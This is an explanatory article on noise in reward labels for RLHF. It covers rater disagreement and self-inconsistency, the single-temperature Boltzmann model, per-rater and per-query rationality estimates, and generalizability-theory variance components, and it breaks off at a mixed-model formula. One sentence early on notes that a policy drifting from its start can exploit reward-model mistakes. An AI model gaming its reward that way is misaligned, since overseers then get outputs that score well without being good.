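# Separating rater, task and occasion noise in the labels used for reward learning

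## What reward labels are and why they vary

Reward learning trains an AI system toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, judge samples of the system's outputs, which are its answers or behaviour. Each judgment is a reward label. An algorithm uses these labels to work out a numerical score, called the reward, and further training pushes the system toward outputs that score higher. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the standard way to turn a text predictor into a chatbot assistant.

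Reward labels vary because raters often disagree about which answer is better, and the same rater may reverse a preference within days. Most reward-learning methods describe all of this variation with one number, the temperature of the Boltzmann choice model. Educational assessment has the same problem when several examiners mark one essay, and researchers there separate the variation due to the examiner, the essay question and the day of marking.

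### From judgments to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps for training a language model with reward labels. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then on example answers that people wrote. The model then produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number as an answer's score. Fitting raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit mistakes in the reward model instead of improving. Some methods, such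 as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the same labels.

The rater can be a person or a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback grew from late 2024, partly through rubrics, which are lists of prompt-specific criteria that a language model uses to score each answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that human judgment nonetheless remains central in safety training, personalization and evaluation. AI raters' scores can also vary with the model used or the wording of the scoring instructions.

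### The forms a label can take

Chatbot users mostly see two forms of label, the thumbs up or down and the choice between two answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a much wider range, using a household robot as an example. An owner watching the robot put things away can say that one placement is better than another (a comparison) or give the performance five out of ten (a rating). The owner can also do the job while the robot observes (a demonstration) or push the robot's arm onto a better path (a correction).

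A stop signal is a less obvious case. If the owner presses the off switch, the robot can infer that halting was better than carrying on. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all of these as choices from a set of options. A comparison and an off switch each offer two options, while a demonstration is a choice among everything the demonstrator could have done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six types of feedback, including descriptive feedback, which concerns features of behaviour in general, such as a rule that the remote control always belongs on the armrest.

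### How one label could have come out differently

Liu and colleagues take a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many chatbots. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises the user to check recent sources. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

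Even in that case, which looks easy because Zuma left office in 2018, a rater who does not follow South African politics might prefer the short, confident answer. Raters often disagree on more subjective material. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three annotators judged which of two answers was better. The three possible pairs of annotators picked the same winner in 49%, 61% and 63% of cases, and the lowest figure is no better than chance. Three people are too few to show how much raters differ in general, but the result is hard to reconcile with one shared preference plus a little carelessness. Raters also differ in how high they score. When annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, scored items one at a time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10%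 of the time and another 81%.

The same rater could also have chosen differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They took the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". That difference makes sense, but with so few cases it could be chance. Some of the other 24 cases may not be reversals, because the scale had a middle option, "about the same".

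Ghafouri and colleagues found a more extreme case in PRISM. One annotator scored the same exchange, in which the user types "Hello" and the chatbot offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They picked it from 44 cases selected for score differences of at least 15 points, so it illustrates how far a rater's scores can move but not how often they do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward. Raters who share a workplace could then shift in the same direction, and averaging over more of them would not remove the shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

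Labels can also vary because of the prompt. "Is Kanye a good role model?", also from PRISM, has no right answer, unlike a question about who holds an office. One annotator scored the same neutral reply to it 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues think the reply may have seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise describes pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that trained annotators could not confidently say which answer was better.

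The wording of a prompt may also affect its rating. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a reactor and 0 to another. No annotator in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so some of the gap may be the kind of variation seen in the "Hello" ratings rather than an effect of wording.

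Labels also depend on the form of the question. If the rater had scored the two answers about South Africa separately, from 1 to 7, each might have looked fine. The contradiction between the two names is plain only when the answers are side by side. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers and checked whether both forms favoured the same one. In 500 comparisons by people, the two forms agreed only 41% of the time. In another 45% of cases, one form gave a tie where the other gave a winner, and in the remaining 14% the forms favoured opposite answers. The change of form doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because people also disagree within a single form. On comparisons alone, human agreement was 63%, counting half a point where only one side had called a tie.

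Last, the pair a rater sees depends on when in training it was generated. A later model would be unlikely to answer "Jacob Zuma", and the rater would instead compare two correct answers that differ in tone. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot models of that name, covers about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over those weeks the models improved, Meta asked for harder prompts and hired more annotators, and raters marked a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta's explanation is that two good answers are hard to tell apart, but the batch totals cannot separate the effect of better answers from the effects of harder prompts and new raters.

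### Occasion and training stage

Occasion and training stage are easy to confuse because both change over time. An occasion is a session in which a rater gives labels. The same rater can judge the same output on two occasions, and if the label changes, the output cannot be the reason. A training stage is the point in training when the model produced the outputs. A new stage brings new outputs, so a change in the labels may reflect the raters, the outputs or both.

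Separating the effect of training stage from the effect of occasion takes planning. An experimenter can save outputs from early and late in training and show them to raters in one session, which varies the stage and holds the occasion fixed. Repeating the session a few days later with the same outputs varies the occasion and holds the stage fixed. If a company labels only the newest model's outputs, stage and occasion change together, and it cannot tell their effects apart.

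### Dependencies, facets and interactions

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes software of the same name for running experiments on how people give feedback. It lists six things that may affect the quality of feedback, sorted by whether such experiments can separate them.

| Dependency | What may change the quality of a label | Can studies with human subjects disentangle it? |
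|---|---|---|
| Type | The form of the feedback, such as a comparison or a rating | Yes |
| Task | The complexity of the task and the variety of good solutions | Yes |
| Progress | The phase of training | Yes |
| Personality | The rater's character and background, such as tolerance for frustration | Partly |
| Knowledge | The rater's expertise in the subject | Partly |
| Demand | The mental effort that the feedback takes | Partly |

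The split follows what an experimenter controls. An experimenter can choose the form of feedback, the task, and the stage the outputs come from. They can't assign personality, and raters who know more about a subject probably also find it less tiring to judge, so these factors are hard to separate. This is often a minor problem, because a study with several labels from each rater can estimate how much raters differ overall without knowing whether personality or expertise causes the differences. The list has no entry for the occasion. Demand comes closest, since effort may tire a rater over a session.

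Assessment researchers would call most of these facets. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the rater, the task or the occasion. The object of measurement is what the scores are supposed to distinguish, which in reward learning is the output. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on AI raters, that a facet can affect scores in two ways. It can move them all up or down together, which is a main effect, or change how the outputs rank, which is an interaction.

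Suppose one rater scores the Ramaphosa answer 6 and the Zuma answer 3, and a second rater scores them 5 and 2. The second rater ranks the answers in the same order but is one point harsher on both, which is a main effect of the rater. If the second rater instead scores them 3 and 5, the two raters disagree about which answer is better, which is an interaction between rater and output. This interaction may come from a lasting preference for short answers or from a slip that the rater would not repeat. Only a second label from the same rater on the same outputs can help to tell which.

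Facets can also interact. A rater may be strict only when tired, or reliable on programming questions but erratic on moral ones. Metz and colleagues propose, as a simplification, treating the reliability of feedback as a weighted sum with one term per dependency. This sum has no term for a rater whose reliability depends on the subject. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that give each annotator a single reliability number.

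### The log-odds scale

Comparing the size of these effects takes a common unit. Ratings come in points on some scale, but a comparison yields only a winner, so reward models usually work in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the standard model of comparisons, the gap *d* between the reward scores of two answers is the log-odds that a rater picks the higher-scoring one:

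P(rater picks the higher-scoring answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

Log-odds are convenient because influences on a choice can be added together. Suppose a rater's liking for cautious answers adds 1 unit to the log-odds of picking the cautious one. If two answers are otherwise level, this raises the chance of picking the cautious answer from 50% to 73%. If the cautious answer is already ahead by 2 units, the chance rises only from 88% to 95%. The rater's liking has the same effect in log-odds both times, even though the percentage changes differ.

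If a rater picks one of two answers 80% of the time, independently on each day, the two choices will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, which is the rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports for its three-day repeat. An 80% chance corresponds to a gap of about 1.4. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard and that there are no ties.

### The question

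Few existing datasets can show where inconsistency in reward labels comes from. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that preference data often include timestamps, less reliably include rater identities, and usually have no record of workload or breaks. Yet anyone who pays for labels has to guess how much of the noise comes from each source, because the best way to spend the budget depends on it. With a budget of three labels per pair, they could have three raters label each pair once, have one rater label it on three different days, or collect single labels on three times as many prompts.

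## The single-temperature Boltzmann model of label noise

The logistic formula for comparisons has no setting for how careful a rater is. The Boltzmann model adds one, the rationality coefficient β (beta). For two outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds of picking the better output are now β times the reward gap. At a gap of 1, a rater with a β of 0.5 picks the better output 62% of the time, rising to 73% at a β of 1 and 95% at a β of 3. Whatever the size of the gap, a rater with a β of 0 picks the better output half the time, and as β goes to infinity the rater always picks it. "Temperature", a term from statistical physics, means 1/β, so a high temperature means noisy choices.

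The Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1 is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952 and underlies most reward models. Comparisons alone do not determine β, because doubling it and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers therefore usually leave β at 1 and fit the scale of the rewards instead. The model's substantial assumption is that β is the same for every label.

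### One form for every kind of label

The same model covers choices among any number of options:

P(rater picks c) = e^(β r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β r(c′)) over all options c′)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* applies the Boltzmann model to other kinds of feedback by adding a grounding function, which maps each option to a behaviour that has a reward. For instance, pressing the off switch maps to the path the robot had followed so far and then standing still. Punishment maps to whatever the person had expected the robot to do, because people praise and punish relative to their expectations. An untrodden carpet can also serve as a label, since people who could have walked across it evidently went round.

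For a given β, how often the rater picks the best option depends on the number of options. Suppose one option is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and β is 1. Against a single alternative, the rater picks the best option 73% of the time. Against 999 alternatives, which is closer to the position of someone giving a demonstration, the rater picks it 0.3% of the time. Raising that to 96% would require a β of about 10. Demonstrators aren't shown a list of options, so the developer also has to guess the options, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

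Once all labels have this form, they can be used together in a single estimate of the reward. The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels, and each label can have its own β. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the labels are independent given the reward, and they are not if a rater consistently favours long answers.

### The argument from maximum entropy

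The formula also has a theoretical justification. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives it from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a developer knows only how far a rater's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Under this principle, the developer assumes the most spread-out of them, because any other would build in information the developer does not have. The result is the Boltzmann model, with exactly one β for each average shortfall. For two options one unit apart, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to a β of 1, and a shortfall of 0.5, the result of choosing by coin flip, to a β of 0.

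This argument holds only if the average is all the developer knows. If the developer also has rater identities or repeated labels, maximum entropy no longer implies a single β for all raters.

The practical case for using a single temperature may be stronger. A single temperature takes little data to estimate, and it can partly compensate for errors that are not random.

### Fitting beta to known rewards

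The main test of that practical case is an earlier paper, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), which used a toy world, a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value, and an agent collected these values as it crossed the grid to a goal in the corner. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals.

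The researchers estimated β by giving the simulated person a known reward to pursue, which left β as the only unknown in the formula, and choosing the value that made the person's feedback most probable. With four calibration rewards and five labels for each, their estimates of β had an average error of about 0.05. They then collected five labels for a new, hidden reward and inferred that reward three times, using the fitted β, a default of 1, and the true β. They scored each inference by its regret, the share of the achievable reward that an agent loses by acting on it. A regret of 0 means the agent does as well as it would with the true reward, and a regret of 1 means it does no better than moving at random.

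When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. When they were less noisy than the default implied, using the default made the estimated colour values less accurate, but the agent behaved about as well.

### Why overestimating beta does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions. One is that if a rater picks an option that is worse than the best by an amount s, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−βs), where β is the value the developer assumes. A single mistake therefore counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises. Another is that a higher assumed β concentrates belief on fewer reward functions, so the learner becomes more confident whether or not it is right.

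Suppose A is better than B by 1, and the learner considers only one other possibility, that B is better by 1. If a rater with a β of 0.5 judges the pair five times, there is a 28% chance that they pick the worse output at least three times. After three wrong labels and two right ones, a learner that assumes a β of 0.5 gives the wrong reward a probability of 62%. A learner that assumes a β of 5 gives it 99%, and would act on that belief without hedging.

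In their remaining proposition, Ghosal and colleagues state that when a rater never errs, the true reward is a best-fitting explanation at any assumed β. This is too strong, because a reward function that exaggerates the gap between the chosen option and the others fits even better at any finite β above 0. A weaker claim is enough for their purpose. Under the true reward, a faultless rater's choice is always the most probable one, so assuming too low a β makes the learner cautious but doesn't make the evidence count against the true reward. They advise guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

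The advice does not carry over directly to language models. All the reward functions in the grid world had the same overall size, so rescaling the rewards could not compensate for a wrong β. A neural reward model can learn rewards of any size, so using one wrong β for all labels mostly just rescales its scores. Differences in β between labels are harder to compensate for. If a developer gives careless and careful raters the same β, that value is too high for the careless ones, and their mistakes get too much weight.

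### Biases that a fitted beta can absorb

People also make systematic errors, and Ghosal and colleagues simulated three kinds. A myopic person gives too little weight to later rewards. A person with extremal bias attends mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. An optimist overestimates the chance that things will turn out well. The learner's model included none of these biases, and the learner could adjust only β.

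For demonstrations, fitting β helped with myopia and extremal bias but not with optimism. When a simulated person had moderate myopia and moderate extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a learner with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons, but barely helped with myopic stop signals.

Whether β carries over from one reward to another explains part of this. For a myopic person, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whichever reward they were pursuing, so a value from calibration still worked for a new reward. For an optimist, it varied more. Extreme biases caused another problem. When someone hardly looks ahead, every candidate reward explains their behaviour about equally well, so a Boltzmann model can fit the behaviour closely without showing which reward is the true one.

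### How beta changes which labels are worth collecting

A demonstration seems to carry more information than a comparison, because the person picks one behaviour out of a huge number. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* supports this with an experiment in which demonstrations were the best feedback to request at first and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. But the experiment treated every label as error-free, which amounts to an infinite β.

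Ghosal and colleagues varied β and found that demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback at high β and comparisons were the most informative at low β, even when the simulated person was equally rational in all types. A noisy demonstrator often produces one of the many mediocre behaviours that reveal little about the reward. A comparison can exclude those behaviours and offer two options that differ in an informative way.

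A wrong β can therefore harm learning both when the learner chooses what to ask and when it interprets the answer. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations very unreliable (β = 0.1). The right β mattered mainly for choosing the question, because a learner using the default β underrated comparisons. In another simulation, the assumed β was too high for every feedback type, and the right β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

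### The study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed the value of each colour, so participants knew what to pursue. For demonstrations, they steered the agent with arrow keys at six steps a second, and it kept moving in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and saw a trace of both paths and a count of the steps on each colour.

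For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. The fitted β performed better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and by a wider margin when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). There was no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

The result agrees with the simulations, but it is weak evidence. The 35 trials come from seven people and so are not independent. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult on purpose, which nearly guarantees that a β of 1 would be wrong for them. Every participant gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so practice and fatigue could account for part of the difference between the two. The reward was also shown on the screen, so participants had no opinions of their own to disagree about. Raters of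 chatbot answers are not shown a reward, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to internalize a known one for calibration. Later evidence that feedback types differ in noise comes from larger studies with language models.

### Pooling raters who differ

A separate β for each feedback type still treats all raters as equally noisy. Suppose half the raters have a β of 0.5 and the other half a β of 3, and a developer pools their labels without recording who gave which. The last column shows the β that identical raters would need to produce the pooled choices.

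| Reward gap | Raters with β = 0.5 pick the better output | Raters with β = 3 pick the better output | Pooled | β implied by the pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 65% | 59% | 1.72 |
| 1 | 62% | 95% | 79% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 82% | almost 100% | 91% | 0.77 |
| 6 | 95% | almost 100% | 98% | 0.62 |

No single β fits every row. For very small gaps, the implied β is close to 1.75, the average of the two groups. As the gap grows, the careless raters account for nearly all the errors, and the implied β falls toward 0.5. A developer who estimated β as 1.31 from pairs with a gap of 1 would expect 98% agreement at a gap of 3 but would see 91%.

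The pooled labels still rank the outputs correctly if every pair gets the same mix of raters, but the distances between outputs come out wrong. For four answers worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, comparing neighbours gives a gap of 1.31 each time, for a total of 3.93 from bottom to top, but comparing the top and bottom answers directly gives only 2.30. The distances matter because training a policy with a penalty for drifting involves a trade-off between reward and that penalty.

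*PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, makes the related point that naive pooling fits an average rater who may match no actual rater, just as no rater in the example has a β of 1.31.

### A beta for each rater

The obvious remedy is to record who gave each label and estimate a β for every rater. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this without test questions that have known answers. Its β ranges from 1 for an ideal rater, through 0 for one who clicks at random, to −1 for one who answers backwards. The algorithm estimates each rater's β from how well their choices match the current reward estimates, then re-estimates the rewards with more weight on raters whose β is far from zero, and repeats. It holds the overall size of the rewards fixed because larger rewards could otherwise offset smaller βs.

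The gains on real data were small. In about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly and the new method 79.2%. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 68.0% and 69.6%. The face dataset already excluded workers who failed easy questions, which probably left less for the method to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, methods with a β per worker were the most robust and plain Bradley–Terry lost a lot of accuracy. Estimating a β per rater therefore looks most useful where nobody has screened the raters. Both datasets have correct answers, so a low β there means poor work, but with chatbot answers it may belong to a careful rater whose preferences differ from the majority's.

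The estimates also need enough labels from each person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports reliability scores for the annotators in MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. The scores averaged 0.65, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few examples, so they reveal little about those people's reliability. The usual statistical solution is partial pooling, which moves each rater's estimate toward the group average, and moves it more when the rater has less data. *PEBS* applies partial pooling to the scale and offset of each rater's scores.

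### A share of random answers

Some errors, such as clicking the wrong button or stopping reading, don't depend on how close two outputs are. In the Boltzmann model, errors disappear as the gap between the outputs grows, but in practice these may not. In their 2017 work on learning from comparisons in Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the chance of picking the better output at 95%.

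*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater their own share. Rater *i* follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability qᵢ and otherwise picks at random:

P(rater *i* picks A) = qᵢ / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) + (1 − qᵢ) / 2

A low q and a low β can produce the same accuracy at one gap and very different accuracies at another. At a gap of 1, a rater with a β of 0.5 and a rater with a q of 0.53 both pick the better output 62% of the time. At a gap of 3, the first rater reaches 82% and the second only 74%. When the gap is huge, the first is almost always right, while the second never gets above about 76%. Distinguishing a low q from a low β therefore requires some pairs in which one output is clearly better, but a developer looking for informative comparisons would tend to skip those pairs.

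Random answers also flatten the pooled curve at large gaps, much as a mixture of careful and careless raters does. Without rater identities, a developer cannot easily tell whether some raters are always careless or all raters are sometimes careless.

### A beta for each query

A β per rater assumes that each person is equally consistent on everything they judge. Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They found almost no relationship between annotators' inconsistency and their demographic and psychological characteristics, although inconsistency could still be a stable trait that questionnaires don't capture. In the PluriHarms harm ratings, the theme of the prompt accounted for more of the variation in inconsistency than the annotator did.

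Liu and colleagues describe two more flexible models in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One lets β vary with the type of prompt, and the other calculates β from the rater's background. The second looks less promising if background predicts as little as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β separately for every comparison. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The formula for β is then:

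β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A suspicious choice gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the reward model. Because the judge looks at the choice as well as the question, a choice that avoids a well-known trap keeps its full influence.

The test questions were designed to trigger biases. In a famous one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on their labels with a variable β answered 67.6% of about 2,900 test questions correctly, up from 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, accuracy was under 2%.

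The collapse with a fixed β is expected, because a positive β scales the reward gap but cannot change its sign. If three in four labels favour the wrong answer, the best fit will too. The variable β works by nearly discarding the bad labels, so its success depends on how accurately the judge identifies them. Compared with a fixed β, it raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge spotted with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was close to guessing.

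The labels were simulated and every question had a right answer. Real raters also answer questions without one, such as "Is Kanye a good role model?" For these, a judge has no independent way to tell a biased choice from an unusual opinion, and could remove the raters who disagree with it.

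## Generalizability theory: splitting variance among facets

Giving each rater or each query its own β attributes the noise to one source at a time. Generalizability theory estimates how much noise each of several sources contributes to the same labels. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues published the first article on it in 1963, and a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out in full. Test researchers had mostly relied on classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus a single error term. Like a single temperature, that term combines all sources of error.

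*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates the benefit of splitting variance among facets with a study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Raters' lasting disagreements about particular survivors added only 0.27, but a survivor could seem anxious to one interviewer and calm to the other, and this added 1.82. More raters would not have reduced this variance, because they would all have scored the same interviews.

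### The universe score

Any score comes from particular conditions, such as one examiner on one day, but other conditions would have been equally acceptable. Cronbach and colleagues took the ideal score to be roughly "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations", and named it the universe score. For reward labels, the universe score is the average label an output would get across all acceptable raters and occasions. The universe of generalization is the set of conditions that this average covers.

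The investigator decides which conditions are acceptable. In the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) imagines one researcher who wants college instructors with a doctorate in English to mark essays and another who wants high-school teachers, and neither is wrong. Similarly, the developer of a medical chatbot could accept only doctors as raters, or any adult. An answer's universe score may differ between these two cases, and so may the amount of error in a label.

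Kishore shows how much this choice can matter, using simulated AI raters. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But a researcher who would accept other models and prompt wordings must count differences between them as error. With those differences included, the reliability of a single score was only 0.74.

A universe score can also differ from true quality. If all acceptable raters overrate long answers, long answers have higher universe scores. Kishore built this bias into the simulated AI raters, and measured reliability rose because the raters all rewarded length. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, note more generally that bias can reduce validity without reducing reliability.

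### Crossed and nested facets

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. Raters are crossed with outputs if all raters label all outputs, and nested within outputs if each output has its own raters. When raters are nested, an output's low score may mean that the output is poor or that its raters are strict. As ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain in *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data* (2022), a rater's severity cannot be separated from that rater's opinion of the particular output in nested data.

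Occasions can be nested too. PSYC 520's *Generalizability Theory*, a set of lecture notes, uses a diary study in which people answered the same questions for ten days, but not the same ten days, so one person's second day did not correspond to another's. Sessions don't correspond either when remote raters log in whenever they like. If their scores change between sessions, we cannot tell from the data whether something affected everyone or each rater had good and bad days.

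Brennan recommends a fully crossed design for the G-study, the study that estimates the variance components. Researchers can use crossed results to predict how a nested design would perform, but they usually can't do the reverse.

### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random if its conditions represent a larger set, and fixed if the investigator cares only about the conditions in the study. Brennan's example is a writing test with three essay questions and two raters. From the same data, the test's reliability is 0.74 if the questions represent all similar questions, and 0.88 if every future test will use the same three. The second figure is higher because a student's knack for those particular questions counts as part of the universe score instead of as error. That figure applies only to tests that use those questions.

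Raters are usually a random facet, since a developer wants to know what other raters would have said. But nobody draws raters at random from a list of all possible raters, and the psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test researchers who assumed random sampling were misdescribing what they did. Shavelson and Webb suggest a looser standard, exchangeability, under which a facet can count as random if conditions from outside the study could replace those in it. This standard works for raters whom a company recruits and trains in the same way, but less well for a team of friends.

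Feedback type fails this test. A developer chooses from a handful of types, such as comparisons, ratings and demonstrations, and plans to use those same types again. A stop signal can't replace a rating the way one trained rater can replace another. The variance among all possible types is also hard to estimate, because a study with two types has only one difference to estimate it from. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) has this difficulty with the two essays each candidate wrote, and recommends caution about the resulting estimate.

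Feedback type is therefore better treated as a fixed facet. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) similarly treats the kind of rater, human or AI, as fixed and individual raters as random.

One way to handle a fixed facet is to average over it. Shavelson and Webb doubt that this always makes sense. Their example is a study that averaged teachers' behaviour across reading and mathematics lessons, although they teach the two subjects quite differently. Averaging a rating in points with a demonstration makes even less sense. The alternative is to estimate a separate set of variance components for each level of the facet, such as each feedback type. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) does this for eight scales that raters used to score children's writing. Its method also estimates how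 closely the universe scores on different scales correlate, which for reward labels would show whether the same outputs score well under two feedback types.

### The seven components

Suppose raters score many answers to the same prompt, and every rater scores every answer on every occasion. Let *o* stand for the output, *r* for the rater and *t* (for time) for the occasion. The theory writes each label X as an overall mean μ plus seven effects:

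Xₒᵣₜ = μ + νₒ + νᵣ + νₜ + νₒᵣ + νₒₜ + νᵣₜ + νₒᵣₜ

Each ν is a deviation; νᵣ, for example, is the difference between rater *r*'s average score and the overall mean. In this model, the effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of a label is the sum of seven variance components. The values below are invented and are in squared rating points.

| Component | Variance | Share | Meaning for reward labels |
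|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.40 | 33.3% | Some outputs have higher universe scores than others. |
| Rater | 0.10 | 8.3% | Some raters are harsher than others on everything (severity). |
| Occasion | 0.02 | 1.7% | All raters score higher in one session than in another, perhaps after a change of instructions. |
| Output-by-rater | 0.20 | 16.7% | A rater consistently likes certain outputs more or less than other raters do (rater taste). |
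| Output-by-occasion | 0.03 | 2.5% | All raters change their minds about one output, for example when an election makes it out of date. |
| Rater-by-occasion | 0.03 | 2.5% | One rater is harsher than usual for a whole session. |
| Residual | 0.42 | 35.0% | One rater scores one output unusually in one session, through a slip or anything else that the study did not record. |

The variance components add up to 1.20. Their square roots are standard deviations in rating points, 0.63 for the outputs' universe scores and 0.65 for the residual. The leftover noise in a single label is therefore about as large as the typical difference in quality between outputs.

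The model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes this as usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced categories.

### Estimating the components

Suppose five raters score 50 outputs on two occasions, which gives 500 labels, or ten per output. Averaging each output's ten labels and taking the variance of those averages overestimates the output component. The raters' slips and tastes don't cancel out completely over ten labels, so the averages would differ somewhat even if all the outputs were equally good.

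Analysis of variance corrects for this with mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that are free to vary. Brennan gives the value that each mean square should have on average, as a combination of variance components. For this design and the invented components, four of them are:

| Mean square | Combination of components | Expected value |
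|---|---|---|
| Residual | residual | 0.42 |
| Output-by-rater | residual + 2 × output-by-rater | 0.82 |
| Output-by-occasion | residual + 5 × output-by-occasion | 0.57 |
| Output | residual + 2 × output-by-rater + 5 × output-by-occasion + 10 × output | 4.97 |

An analyst estimates the variance components from the mean squares in the data. The residual component is 0.42. The output-by-rater component is (0.82 − 0.42) / 2 = 0.20. The output component is (4.97 − 0.82 − 0.57 + 0.42) / 10 = 0.40. The formula adds back 0.42 because subtracting both 0.82 and 0.57 removes the residual twice. The rater, occasion and rater-by-occasion components come from similar subtractions.

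Most analysts now fit a mixed model instead, which estimates all the components together. In the R package lme4, the model for this design is one line:

`lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|output) + (1|rater) + (1|occasion) + (1|output:rater) + (1|output:occasion) + (1|rater:occasion))`

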